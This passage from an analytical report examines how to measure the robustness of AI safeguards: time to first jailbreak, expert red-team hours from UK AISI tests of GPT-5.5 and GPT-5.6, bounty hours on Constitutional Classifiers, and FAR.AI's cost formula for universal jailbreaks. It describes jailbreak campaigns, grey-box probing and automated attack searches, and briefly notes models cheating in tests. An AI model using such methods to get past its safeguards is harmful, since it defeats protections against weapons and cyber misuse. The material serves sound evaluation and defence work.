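An official told Axios that no other model was a national security threat because none matched Mythos, which suggests the government was less concerned with these particular flaws than with what Mythos can do. If so, any gap in Fable 5's safeguards is alarming, since a similar technique might bring out more of Mythos's capabilities. Tom's Hardware reported the view of David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak before the government acted. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5* repeats a report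 by the news outlet Semafor that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used it. That suspicion should carry little weight because its sources were unnamed and the evidence was unclear.

Anthropic's argument that attackers gained almost nothing is strong if its comparison with other models is right, but Anthropic ran that comparison itself. Its description of the output as routine defensive work is harder to accept, because its later list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block includes writing exploits as a high-risk activity. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* also describes the jailbreak as getting help that the model isn't supposed to give. So the safeguard partly failed, even if the failure was of little use to anyone.

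Before Fable 5 came back, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The fix took about 20 days, from Amazon's call to the model's return, but the public could use the unrepaired model for only about one of those days. Anthropic says a US government testing center examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

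### A scale for severity

The dispute led Anthropic to draft a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It rates a jailbreak on the four axes described earlier. Anthropic adds the four scores and converts the total into a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

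If a jailbreak gives attackers no capability gain (the first axis) beyond the tools they already have, scoring stops at CJS-0, however easy or widely known the technique is. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise that level, for instance if no quick repair exists or if a narrow technique has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it. On Anthropic's account of the evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would start at CJS-0. An assessor who shared the government's worries would probably find some capability gain and have to score the other three axes.

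Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. The flaw became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find it then, when no other tool could, would get a serious rating. The same jailbreak would get CJS-0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

Rating a jailbreak partly by how far it takes attackers beyond what they can get elsewhere is sensible for deciding how urgently to respond, but it makes breaks harder to time. Suppose the clock stops at the first jailbreak rated CJS-2 or higher. As rival models improve, fewer of a model's answers will go beyond what attackers can get elsewhere, so its safeguards will seem to last longer even if nobody has changed them. A jailbreak's rating can also rise after its discovery, since a secret technique scores higher once someone publishes it. A useful record would therefore need the date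 of the discovery, the date of each rating, and the tools the assessor used for comparison.

It also matters who does the rating, because a developer that grades jailbreaks of its own models has a reason to grade them low. Techzine objected to Anthropic laying the groundwork for rules that would bind its competitors, and noted that OpenAI was not among the partners. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since proposed its own rating system. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, describes it as covering capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which are close to Anthropic's axes.

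### One release, four dates

How long Fable 5's safeguards lasted depends on which of these events counts as the break. The last column leaves out the period when Anthropic suspended the model.

| Standard for a break | Earliest evidence | Days after release | Days open to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known jailbreak works at all | 0DIN, June 9 | 0 | 0 |
| The model gives help that its safeguards should block | Amazon, June 11 | 2 | 2 |
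| An attacker gets help that other models can't give | None by June 30, according to Anthropic | More than 21 | More than 3 |
| A universal jailbreak | None in FAR.AI's tests by July 29 | More than 50 | More than 31 |

The times for the third and fourth standards are right-censored, and both depend on who was looking for jailbreaks. The third relies on Anthropic's account, and the government might not agree with it. The fourth comes from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), in which FAR.AI reports no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 below an estimated $14,000. Someone with more money or better ideas might have found one and kept it secret.

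The standard matters much less for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The jailbreak from its predecessor worked on every request in every domain that FAR.AI tested, so the time to break is zero whether the standard is a single harmful answer or a universal jailbreak. Whether the jailbreak gave attackers help they couldn't get elsewhere is less certain, because Struppek and colleagues didn't compare the model's answers with those of other tools. A safeguard is probably weak if the first minor break and the first universal one come at the same time, while a long gap between them, as with Fable 5, suggests that the outer layers still worked after the first one failed.

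The public claims about GPT-5 establish only that its safeguards were broken by the loosest standard, a single harmful answer. A jailbreak produced a Molotov cocktail recipe within a day of release. That isn't evidence that the same jailbreak would have worked on questions about nerve agents, or that the recipe made anyone more dangerous.

### Is the time getting longer?

Dataconomy reported in August 2025 that, for about a year and a half, Pliny had broken nearly every major OpenAI model within hours or days of its release. The first claimed breaks in 2026 came about as quickly. If a claim is enough to count as a break, which is the loosest standard, the time from release to first break has stayed between zero and a few days since early 2024, with no visible trend.

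Safeguards may still be improving, since calendar time measures robustness poorly when a large crowd attacks every new model at once. Suppose 1,000 people try to break a model on its first day, and each has a 0.1 percent chance per hour of finding a minor jailbreak. Together they will find one per hour on average. If the next model is ten times harder to break, the average wait for the first jailbreak rises to ten hours, but the chance of finding one within a day is still about 91 percent. News reports would probably describe both models as broken on day one. For the average wait to reach four days, a model would have to be about a hundred times harder to break than the first. If the crowd also grew, even that improvement might not be visible.

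Stricter standards leave more room to show improvement, but too few dated cases are public to use them. AIM Intelligence claimed a nearly universal jailbreak of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in 30 minutes, while FAR.AI's tests found none for Anthropic's Fable 5 in more than 50 days. If comparable, these results would show an enormous gain in four months, but the first comes from an unconfirmed press release, and the two groups used different attackers and different definitions of a break. Comparing Fable 5 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro would show a difference between two companies rather than a change over time.

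The lack of a known break for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 is also weak evidence. OpenAI reports that Astra is more resistant to jailbreaks, which may be why no dated claim against it has become prominent. But a break that was reported privately would also leave no public record. Aliyeva's *AI can create bioweapons and plan assassinations* reports that the security-testing firm Mindgard found jailbreaks for two models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI in July and notified the company by email on July 27. Anyone relying on public announcements would have counted those models as unbroken until the news came out.

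New versions also shorten the time for which older ones are observed. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* covers results for GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which have already succeeded the versions in the table. If attackers move on to each new version, they may never test an older one enough to show how long its safeguards would have lasted. The tracker's operator, Gray Swan, found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, but the article gives no dates of first breaks to add to the record.

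The public record therefore does not show that safeguards are taking either more or less time to break. Someone usually claims to have broken a prominent model's safeguards within days of its release, and this was as true of Fable 5 as of models with much weaker safeguards. 0DIN's counts are better evidence of progress at Anthropic than any of the dates, even though they come from a fixed set of old attacks.

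## How much expert work does it take to break a safeguard?

A timed test can measure how much work goes into breaking a safeguard, which the date of the break doesn't show. The organizers know who is attacking, record the hours, and can have the same people attack one system after another.

The most useful public series of such tests comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested leading models since November 2023. Its staff act as attackers and try to get answers that break a company's own policies. They look for universal jailbreaks that produce answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. By December 2025 they had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested, so the results differ only in how many hours that took.

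### Ten minutes and seven hours

In its best-known comparison, AISI compared two leading systems, Model A and Model B, released six months apart during 2024 and 2025. Expert testers tried to get both to help with biological misuse. They broke Model A's safeguards in ten minutes by finding and using a publicly known weakness. For Model B, they had to develop a new universal jailbreak, which took more than seven hours. AISI reports that the two attacks performed similarly but that Model B required about 40 times as much expert effort.

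This is strong evidence that some safeguards have become harder to break, because the testers came from the same organization, the requests were of the same kind, and the attacks were about equally effective. Davies, whose team did the work, said that six months earlier he would have been very happy to hear of a model that took seven hours to break.

However, the 40-fold figure isn't a like-for-like comparison, because the seven hours for Model B include inventing an attack, while the ten minutes for Model A leave out the time somebody else had spent inventing the public one. If that had taken five hours, Model B would have taken only about 1.4 times as long as Model A to break from scratch. Ten minutes is still the right figure for someone who wants to misuse Model A today, since they can copy the attack. The comparison therefore combines two improvements: Model B withstood the attacks already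 in circulation, which a test with a fixed attack set could also have shown, and breaking it with a new attack took an expert most of a working day.

The seven hours also apply only to the first attacker. If the new jailbreak became public, the next person might need minutes.

AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts did to develop an attack like the one on Model B. That is plausible, but AISI reports no measured time for novices. It also warns that its compliance rate for these two models doesn't measure whether the answers were accurate or usable by a novice.

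The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), describes the change as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between "model generations". AISI doesn't name the developers, and its report describes the models only as two leading systems. The figure therefore may not mean that one company's new model was 40 times harder to break than its old one, as the press release's wording could suggest. If the models came from different companies, some of the gap may reflect how much each company invests in safeguards.

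### Differences among systems of the same age

When Davies's team attacked the latest models from several companies, some took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours, a tenfold difference. One model took about five hours to break for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm, a thirtyfold difference. By comparison, the difference between Models A and B was 40-fold. As AISI points out, progress can look rapid or very slow depending on which systems and topics someone chooses to measure.

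Companies have built some safeguards for a single topic, which leaves other topics less protected. Some topics are also easier to defend because they have fewer legitimate uses, so a company can block more requests without turning away honest customers. Computer security is harder because defenders and attackers often want the same help.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 (the safety report published with the model) gives figures that fit this explanation. On deliberately difficult examples, OpenAI's monitors caught 94.8 percent of the biological cases and 80.6 percent of the cyber cases, so they missed nearly four times as large a share of the cyber cases. The two sets contain different examples, so this isn't a direct comparison of difficulty, but it suggests that an attacker has more gaps to find in the cyber safeguards.

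Protection can vary within one topic. AISI found that models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. The working time to break is zero for those requests, even if a universal jailbreak for the same topic takes hours to develop.

People who download open-weight models can cheaply remove the refusal training and switch off any separate monitor. AISI's experts broke the safeguards on these models much faster than those on well-defended closed models, and about as fast as those on closed models from companies with weaker safeguards. Early evidence suggests that developers can keep a model from learning some dangerous skills by removing certain material from its training data, but AISI is unsure how well this works in practice. Until data removal works well, a time measured on a company's own service doesn't show how long safeguards would last if the company released the model's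 weights.

To test whether more intelligent models are harder to jailbreak, AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, with their resistance to attack. The correlation was weak, at about 0.3 (R² = 0.097), so differences in GPQA scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. Davies describes the more capable models as a bit more robust, though not dramatically so.

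The robustness scores in that comparison are success rates, not hours. AISI measured them using attacks selected from a public competition, so they have the weaknesses of any fixed attack set. But the timed tests support the same conclusion. When one model takes five hours to break on one topic and ten minutes on others, its general intelligence can't explain the difference. AISI credits the companies' work, including safety training, extra monitors, and finding and fixing universal jailbreaks faster. It adds that a more capable model may be easier to attack if its monitor is too weak to understand everything the model can.

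### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

The next published expert time was for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), AISI's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyber misuse. The jailbreak got the model to give prohibited help on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-step tasks.

OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. AISI couldn't verify that the final safeguards worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reasonably took the six-hour break as further proof that jailbreaks remain a serious weakness, but the six-hour figure applies only to the version AISI attacked. The version that customers received may have taken longer to break, and nobody has published a time for it.

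OpenAI also hired outside red-teamers and reports that the final safeguards blocked every serious jailbreak it had verified from their work, in both biology and cybersecurity. This shows that OpenAI could fix weaknesses once it knew about them, but not how many hours the same people would have needed to find another.

The tests of GPT-5.6 come closer to answering that. AISI attacked the model's safeguards over several rounds, and OpenAI improved them after each set of findings. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours. By launch, OpenAI had worked on fixing the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones.

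These breaks were serious because some of AISI's jailbreaks worked throughout long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. According to OpenAI, meaningful help with a cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. The jailbroken model also seemed to keep its usual skill on public tests of offensive hacking.

Knowing how long each round took would help show whether the safeguards were getting harder to break. If the first break took two hours and the fourth took twenty, the repairs were making the safeguards much stronger, even though every round ended in a break. If all four took two hours, OpenAI was fixing individual gaps but leaving others that were just as easy to find. The phrase "often developed within hours" is consistent with either case.

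OpenAI's own automated search for GPT-5.6 jailbreaks used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip, or about 80 years on a single one. With the safeguards working, the best universal jailbreak it found let the model complete 10 percent of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity test, compared with 83 percent when OpenAI turned blocking off. After further repairs, that 10 percent fell to zero. AISI's experts seem to have achieved more in a few hours than OpenAI did with all that computing, at least with the methods OpenAI was using.

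Expert hours may become harder to interpret as automated methods improve. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If an expert spends one hour setting up a program that then runs for a week, the working time is one hour, which leaves out most of the effort behind the attack.

### Testers who can see inside the safeguards

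AISI's testers had several advantages over an ordinary attacker when testing GPT-5.6. OpenAI showed them the exact wording of its policies, its safety monitor's written reasoning, and how its classifiers had labeled each exchange. Testers call this grey-box access because they can see some but not all of the system's inner workings. It lets them find out immediately which safeguard stopped a request, which an outsider may not know.

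The extra information probably made the measured times shorter. OpenAI says the information let testers probe likely weak points far more systematically than ordinary access would have. Based on its own work with the British and American governments, Anthropic similarly concludes in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that deeper access makes red-teaming more effective. But OpenAI doesn't compare the same testers' times with and without the extra access, so we can't convert AISI's hours into the hours an outsider would need.

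When deciding whether to release a model, it makes sense to give testers too much help rather than too little. If they need a week even with grey-box access, most outsiders will probably need longer. To measure progress, however, testers need the same access to each model. OpenAI called the access it gave testers of GPT-5.6 "unprecedented", which suggests that earlier testers had less. Safeguards could therefore have improved between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 even if AISI needed no more time to break them. A company could also make its safeguards appear to last longer by giving testers less access.

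OpenAI's work with private red-teaming organizations allows a somewhat better comparison. Four organizations tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month, starting on June 3, 2026, and OpenAI reports that it dealt with all their findings before launch. Four also tested the later GPT-6 Astra. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), they found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which require an attack to unlock prohibited help and account for how much skill the model loses.

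This is some evidence that Astra is harder to break. It would be stronger if OpenAI had published how many hours each group of testers worked and how many of the GPT-5.6 findings would have met the criteria it used for Astra. The testers' access may also have changed. Private testers of GPT-5.6 could read the safety monitor's reasoning, while for Astra OpenAI mentions only feedback on which stages of the safeguards blocked an attempt.

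OpenAI's red-teamers had more access to Astra than the private organizations did, and much of their work used the model's reasoning and OpenAI's internal policies. They found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help write exploits, and OpenAI then added protections against them. The private organizations' failure to find a qualifying jailbreak therefore doesn't mean that none existed.

OpenAI's account of jailbreak testing for Astra doesn't include a round of testing by AISI or any figures for person-hours. Since April 2026, AISI's red team has mostly posted about other subjects, such as models that cheat in tests and the monitors companies use internally. The public series of AISI's times to break safeguards therefore seems to have stopped, for now, at GPT-5.6.

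### Thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak

Anthropic's tests of its Constitutional Classifiers involved many more hours of attacks. In the first, by Sharma and colleagues, attackers spent an estimated 4,720 hours without producing an accepted universal jailbreak, more than 600 times as long as AISI spent on Model B.

A system can survive thousands of hours of attacks by one group and still have weaknesses that another group can find. Davies says his team also worked with Anthropic on Constitutional Classifiers, found a number of attacks, and helped to fix them, though he doesn't give the hours or say which version they attacked. So it would be a mistake to conclude that Anthropic's safeguards were 600 times stronger.

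Part of the explanation is that hours from different people don't add up. Suppose a jailbreak takes 60 hours because the attacker has to learn how the safeguards behave and then build on that knowledge. A hundred people working separately for 40 hours each would spend 4,000 hours and find nothing, while one person working for 60 hours would succeed. Real attackers vary in skill and luck, so the difference would rarely be this stark, but the total can still be large even if nobody worked on the problem for very long.

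Experience also carries over from one test to the next. AISI's testers look for new attacks day to day and have done so with most of the leading companies. OpenAI prefers private testers who have worked on several of its launches, because they already know its policies and can refine their earlier methods. The hours these experienced testers record on a new model don't include the time they spent learning on earlier ones. A first-time participant in a bounty program has to do much of that learning during the test.

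The choice of attacker also mattered in Anthropic's later tests, where experts found universal jailbreaks that bounty participants had missed. Red-teamers spent 1,736 hours on the final version built by Cunningham and colleagues, compared with 4,720 in the first test. This doesn't mean the newer system is weaker, because both totals are only lower limits.

The same caution applies to the roughly 5,000 hours OpenAI's red-teamers spent on GPT-5, since Davies says AISI found several attacks on that model too. To learn how hard GPT-5 was to break, a reader would need to know who found each serious break and how far into those hours it came.

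### Counting attempts

Some researchers count attempts instead of hours. A computer can record every attempt exactly, while researchers often have to estimate hours, so attempts are convenient for large public contests. One example is the Agent Security Challenge, which AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan. Participants tried to make AI models misbehave in a range of situations. The attacks AISI used to compare robustness with GPQA scores came from this contest.

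The number of attempts is a poor measure of work, however, because one person might paste in an old attack while another spends a day preparing a single message. If a new safeguard forces people to think harder before each attempt, the number of attempts could fall while the hours spent rise.

OpenAI measures effort by the number of attempts in a test of GPT-6 Astra against automated attackers that adjust to the model's answers over several turns. The model passes at a budget of n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Astra did better than earlier models, even though OpenAI hadn't trained it against these attackers. An automated attacker's attempts are more alike than those of a person, who might think for a day between tries, so the result is a useful measure of effort for that attacker. But OpenAI tested the model alone, without the classifiers and other safeguards that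 a real attacker would have to get past.

### Which times are comparable?

The table gives the published times from AISI, and the main results from other testers.

| System | Topic | Testers | Result | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, 2024–25 | Biology | AISI | Broken in 10 minutes with a public attack | Not stated |
| Model B, six months later | Biology | AISI | Broken in over 7 hours with a new attack | Not stated |
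| Unnamed model | Biology | AISI | Broken in about 5 hours | Not stated |
| The same unnamed model | Other harms | AISI | Broken in about 10 minutes | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Cybersecurity | AISI | Broken in 6 hours | Not stated |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Cybersecurity | AISI | Broken in every round, often within hours | Grey-box |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Mainly cybersecurity | Four private organizations | No qualifying jailbreak; hours not stated | Grey-box |
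| First Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 | Chemical, biological and similar weapons | Bounty participants | No accepted universal jailbreak in about 4,720 hours | Ordinary use of a test system |

Breaking Model B took seven hours of expert work, and breaking GPT-5.5 took six. If expert time had kept growing 40-fold every six months, GPT-5.5 should have taken at least 280 hours. These times do not show that progress has stopped, because AISI broke Model B for biological misuse and GPT-5.5 for cyber misuse, and the topic alone can make a thirtyfold difference.

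One could equally compare GPT-5.5 with the unnamed model that took ten minutes to break for harms other than biology, which would mean expert time grew 36-fold. This comparison may be closer to the truth, because OpenAI had spent several releases building special safeguards for cybersecurity by the time it launched GPT-5.5. But Davies doesn't name the other model or say whether cyberattacks were among the harms tested, so the 36-fold figure is little more than a guess. Each figure also rests on only one or two breaks, so chance could explain much of any difference.

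GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 are a better match because they come from the same company and AISI attacked both for cyber misuse. The attacks showed no sign of a large improvement between them, though the greater access to GPT-5.6 could be hiding one. In cybersecurity, results from OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak prompts are consistent with the experts' findings. GPT-5.5 refused 57 percent of the cyber prompts and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent, a difference within the margin of error. Astra did far better on these prompts, and it was also the model for which the private testers found no qualifying jailbreak.

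In biology, the fixed set could badly mislead a reader about how hard a system is to break. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8 percent of the high-risk biological prompts, about a tenth of its refusal rate for cyber prompts. OpenAI gave the prompts to the model without its monitors, which caught more of the difficult cases in biology than in cybersecurity, so these scores could make the biological safeguards seem much weaker than the cyber ones. The prompts also came from automated attackers that OpenAI had instructed to break earlier models, so low scores for those models are unsurprising. In the tests of GPT-5.5, experts who kept trying could get past the model's own refusals on biology, but OpenAI's classifier identified the most important of those jailbreaks. The time an expert needs to break the complete system would include the work of getting past both the refusals and the classifier.

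## How is the attacker's cost put into money or computation?

Expert testing is slow, and one team's hours are hard to compare with another's. Money and computation are easier to record, because a program can run the attacks and track how much of each they use.

The simplest measure divides what attackers spend by what they achieve. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on attacks that stretch over several messages, gives the cost per successful jailbreak as

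ĉ = b̄ / ASR,

where b̄ is the average amount spent on each harmful request, whether or not the attack worked. The unit can be queries, tokens or anything else the testers record. Suppose attackers average 10 queries per request against a model without safeguards and succeed on 80 percent of requests. After the developer adds safeguards, they average 30 queries and succeed on 20 percent. The cost per success has risen from 12.5 queries to 150, a factor of 12, while the ASR has fallen only by a factor of four. *TRACE* reports the factor of 12, which has no unit and so allows comparisons between tests that record effort differently.

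This is the cost of getting one answer. An attacker who wants a universal jailbreak must find a method and then check that it works across a whole domain. FAR.AI's estimate, published in July 2026, includes both steps.

### FAR.AI's estimate, step by step

Timm and colleagues imagine an attacker with a pool of ready-made jailbreaks, which they call candidates. Each candidate combines several known techniques. The attacker tries the candidates in random order and stops at the first one that proves universal.

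An attempt is one harmful request sent with one candidate. Its price depends on how many tokens it uses and what the provider charges for them through its API, the interface that lets programs use the model.

Most candidates fail, so the attacker first screens each one on 8 requests and drops it unless it works on at least 4. A candidate that passes is tested on 95 more, for a total of 103, and counts as universal if it works on at least 75 percent of the total, or 78 requests.

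Timm and colleagues chose 103 to keep two kinds of error rare. A candidate that truly works on 75 percent of requests should pass at most 5 percent of the time, and one that truly works on 85 percent should pass at least 80 percent of the time. A pass mark of 78 is too low for the first aim, because a candidate with a true rate of 75 percent would reach it almost half the time. The mark would have to be about 85. Timm and colleagues partly make up for this by discounting weaker candidates before they calculate the chance of passing. A candidate that works on 70 percent of requests then adds almost nothing to the estimate, one at 75 percent counts as about a third of a success, and one at 80 percent counts as nearly a whole one.

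With slightly simpler symbols than theirs, the expected cost is

Cost = c̄ × [K₁ + s̄ (K₂ − K₁)] × (n / Σw) × D.

The table defines each symbol and gives it a value for an invented model.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| c̄ | Average price of one attempt | $0.05 |
| K₁ | Requests in the screen | 8 |
| K₂ | Requests in the full test, including the screen | 103 |
| s̄ | Average chance that a candidate passes the screen | 0.04 |
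| n | Candidates in the pool | 100 |
| w | One candidate's chance of passing both the screen and the full test | 1 for four candidates, 0 for the other 96 |
| Σw | Sum of w over the pool, or the expected number of universal jailbreaks in it | 4 |
| D | Correction for near-duplicates | 2.5 |

The attacker tests every candidate with 8 attempts and the 4 percent that survive with another 95, so the average is 8 + 0.04 × 95 = 11.8 attempts per candidate. Four of the 100 candidates are universal jailbreaks, so the attacker tests about 25 to find one. That takes 25 × 11.8 = 295 attempts, which cost $14.75.

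The last step is the correction. For any two candidates u and v, let ρ(u,v) be the number of techniques they share, divided by the number that either of them uses. Techniques common to the whole pool don't count. The correction is

D = Σᵤ Σᵥ w(u) w(v) ρ(u,v) / Σᵥ w(v)².

D is 1 if the successful candidates have nothing in common, and approaches the number of successes if they are all versions of the same idea. In the example, each pair of the four successes overlaps by half. The numerator is 4 (each candidate paired with itself) plus 12 × 0.5, or 10, and the denominator is 4, so D is 2.5. The final estimate is about $37.

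Timm and colleagues argue that ten versions of one trick are harder to find than ten different tricks. That is true for an attacker who explores one type of attack at a time, but their hypothetical attacker picks candidates at random. If four of 100 candidates work, the average wait for the first success is the same whether or not the four are similar. The correction therefore seems to overestimate the cost for the attacker they describe. It would make more sense as a measure of the developer's work, since one repair might stop every version of a single trick.

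The screen affects the estimate more than the correction does. Without it, the attacker in the example would pay for 103 attempts per candidate, and the estimate would rise from $37 to about $322. When Timm and colleagues calculated their real estimates without a screen, the figure for chemical weapons on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from $307 to $3,300.

### What the search found

Timm and colleagues assembled 67 techniques, most adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and a few of their own. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer built another 500 from the same techniques. They tested all 1,500 on leading models from four companies in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

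The actual test had three rounds, one more than the cost formula includes. A candidate had to work on half of 8 requests in a domain, then half of 24 others, and finally 75 percent of the domain's full set of 72. Three automated graders scored each answer for how fully it complied, how relevant it was, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An answer counted only if it passed all three.

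Of the random candidates, 63 were universal in at least one domain on SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, and 18 were on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, either among the random candidates or among the red-teamer's. The headline averages of $58 per jailbreak for Grok and $278 for Gemini are the money spent on the random search divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The other columns in the table are estimates from the formula.

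| Model | Average per jailbreak found | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 | $102 | Over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 | $307 | Over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

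Grok's average for all domains is lower than its estimate for any one of them, mainly because the two figures come from different calculations. The average includes no correction for near-duplicates and no markdown for weaker candidates. In the invented example, running all 100 candidates through both stages would cost $59 and find four jailbreaks, an average of $14.75 per jailbreak, while the formula gives $37.

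FAR.AI has also published simple averages for single domains, which can be lower than the overall average. Suppose testers spend $100 on each of four domains and find the same five jailbreaks in all of them. The average is $20 per jailbreak in each domain but $80 overall, because the full $400 is divided by the same five jailbreaks.

The two calculations can rank domains differently, and so disagree about which of Grok's safeguards most needs work. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, Grok's weakest domain was cyber, with an average of $24 per jailbreak. The formula gives $206 for cyber, the highest of the four domains in which the search broke Grok. One possible explanation is that the cyber jailbreaks were mostly variations on a few ideas, or that many of them only just reached 75 percent.

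The same announcement claims that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked "across every domain we tested", but the results don't support this. The $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and neither search found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology. Most of the jailbreaks from the random search worked in only one domain.

FAR.AI plans to add new models as companies release them, but as of November 2026 its announcement described only the four models from July. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers newer models and reports the chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguards. When the attacker seeks help with chemical weapons, the chance is 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need on average about 71 attempts to break Astra's safeguards once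 and 18 to break Neon's. Converting these numbers to dollars would require the price of an attempt. A single break is also far easier to achieve than a universal jailbreak.

### How far to trust the dollar figures

The estimate rises and falls with the provider's prices. If SpaceXAI halved what it charges for Grok, the cost of a jailbreak would fall from $58 to $29 even though the safeguards were the same. Price also affects comparisons between models. The average cost of a jailbreak is 4.8 times as high for Gemini as for Grok, partly because the random search found 3.5 times as many jailbreaks on Grok and partly because the search cost more on Gemini (about $5,000, compared with $3,700). Dividing by the cost of attacking the same model without safeguards, as *TRACE* does, would remove the effect of price. Outsiders usually can't do this for a closed model, because the company doesn't offer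 them a version without safeguards.

The figures also leave out labor. As The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* explains, they count API credits. Timm and colleagues assume the attacker already has their toolkit, including the 67 techniques, the software that combines them, the graders, and a set of test requests, half of which outside experts reviewed. Someone starting from nothing would have to build or find substitutes for all of this. Even a small amount of skilled work would cost more than the credits. At $60 an hour, the seven hours Davies reports for a well-defended model would come to $420.

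A skilled red-teamer can also reduce the attacker's spending. Of the red-teamer's 500 candidates, 385 were universal jailbreaks on Grok and 231 on Gemini. An attacker choosing candidates at random would need to try an average of about 16 on Grok and 56 on Gemini to find a universal jailbreak, compared with 1.3 and 2.2 from the red-teamer's set. The attacker would need far fewer credits but would also need the red-teamer's time, which Timm and colleagues don't report. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the organization's press release, calls the combined totals from the two searches, 448 and 249, "distinct" jailbreaks. The combinations of techniques are distinct, but many may be nearly the same, which is why the formula includes a correction.

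The formula also leaves out the risk that attackers will lose their accounts. FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts in all. A provider that quickly banned anyone sending so many harmful requests would make the search much more expensive, even if token prices stayed the same.

A more serious limit is that every candidate attack is fixed before the test begins. Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adjust to the model's replies because running them on so many requests would have cost too much. Their dollar figure is therefore the cost of searching a fixed attack set, and it has most of the weaknesses of such a set. FAR.AI has also sent the companies an uncensored copy of its report, so they could train against these techniques before the next test.

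Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks work best against the strongest models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. For example, FAR.AI's bound for GPT-5.6 is over $14,200, enough to pay for about 237 hours of work at $60 an hour. Yet experts at the UK AI Security Institute, who had grey-box access, often broke pre-launch versions of GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards within hours. The two results are compatible, but it would be a mistake to read the $14,200 as the minimum an attacker would have to spend.

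### Why every unbroken model has the same price

The figure of $14,200 appears in all 12 combinations of model and domain where the random search found no universal jailbreak. With no successes, Σw is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost, so Timm and colleagues replace Σw with about 3, a standard allowance for successes that a search of limited size could have missed. The resulting bound depends only on the price of an attempt, the number of attempts per candidate and the number of candidates. If the team had tried 10,000 random candidates and still found nothing, the bound would be ten times as high for the same model with the same safeguards.

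Even so, the formula should give different bounds for different models, because their prices differ. It should also give a far higher bound for an attacker who skips the screen, since each failed candidate would then take 103 attempts instead of 8. Timm and colleagues report $14,200 in both cases. They seem to have applied one common ceiling, but they don't explain how they arrived at it. They write that an attacker would have to spend "at least" this much, but a bound of this kind applies to the average spend, and a lucky attacker could succeed with the first candidate.

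FAR.AI's claim of a more than hundredfold gap between models compares this bound, which comes from the formula, with Grok's $58, which is a simple average. If both figures come from the formula, the gap is still at least 69-fold in the cyber domain and at least 139-fold in the chemical domain. The finding that two models broke easily while two didn't break at all doesn't depend on the formula.

The ceiling is a bigger problem for measuring progress. Timm and colleagues also tested older models and found no universal jailbreak for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. Anthropic's and OpenAI's newer models get the same result as the ones they replaced, so the dollar figure can't show whether either company improved. 0DIN's catalog of old jailbreaks did show a change between the two Anthropic models, as the number that worked fell from 91 to 11.

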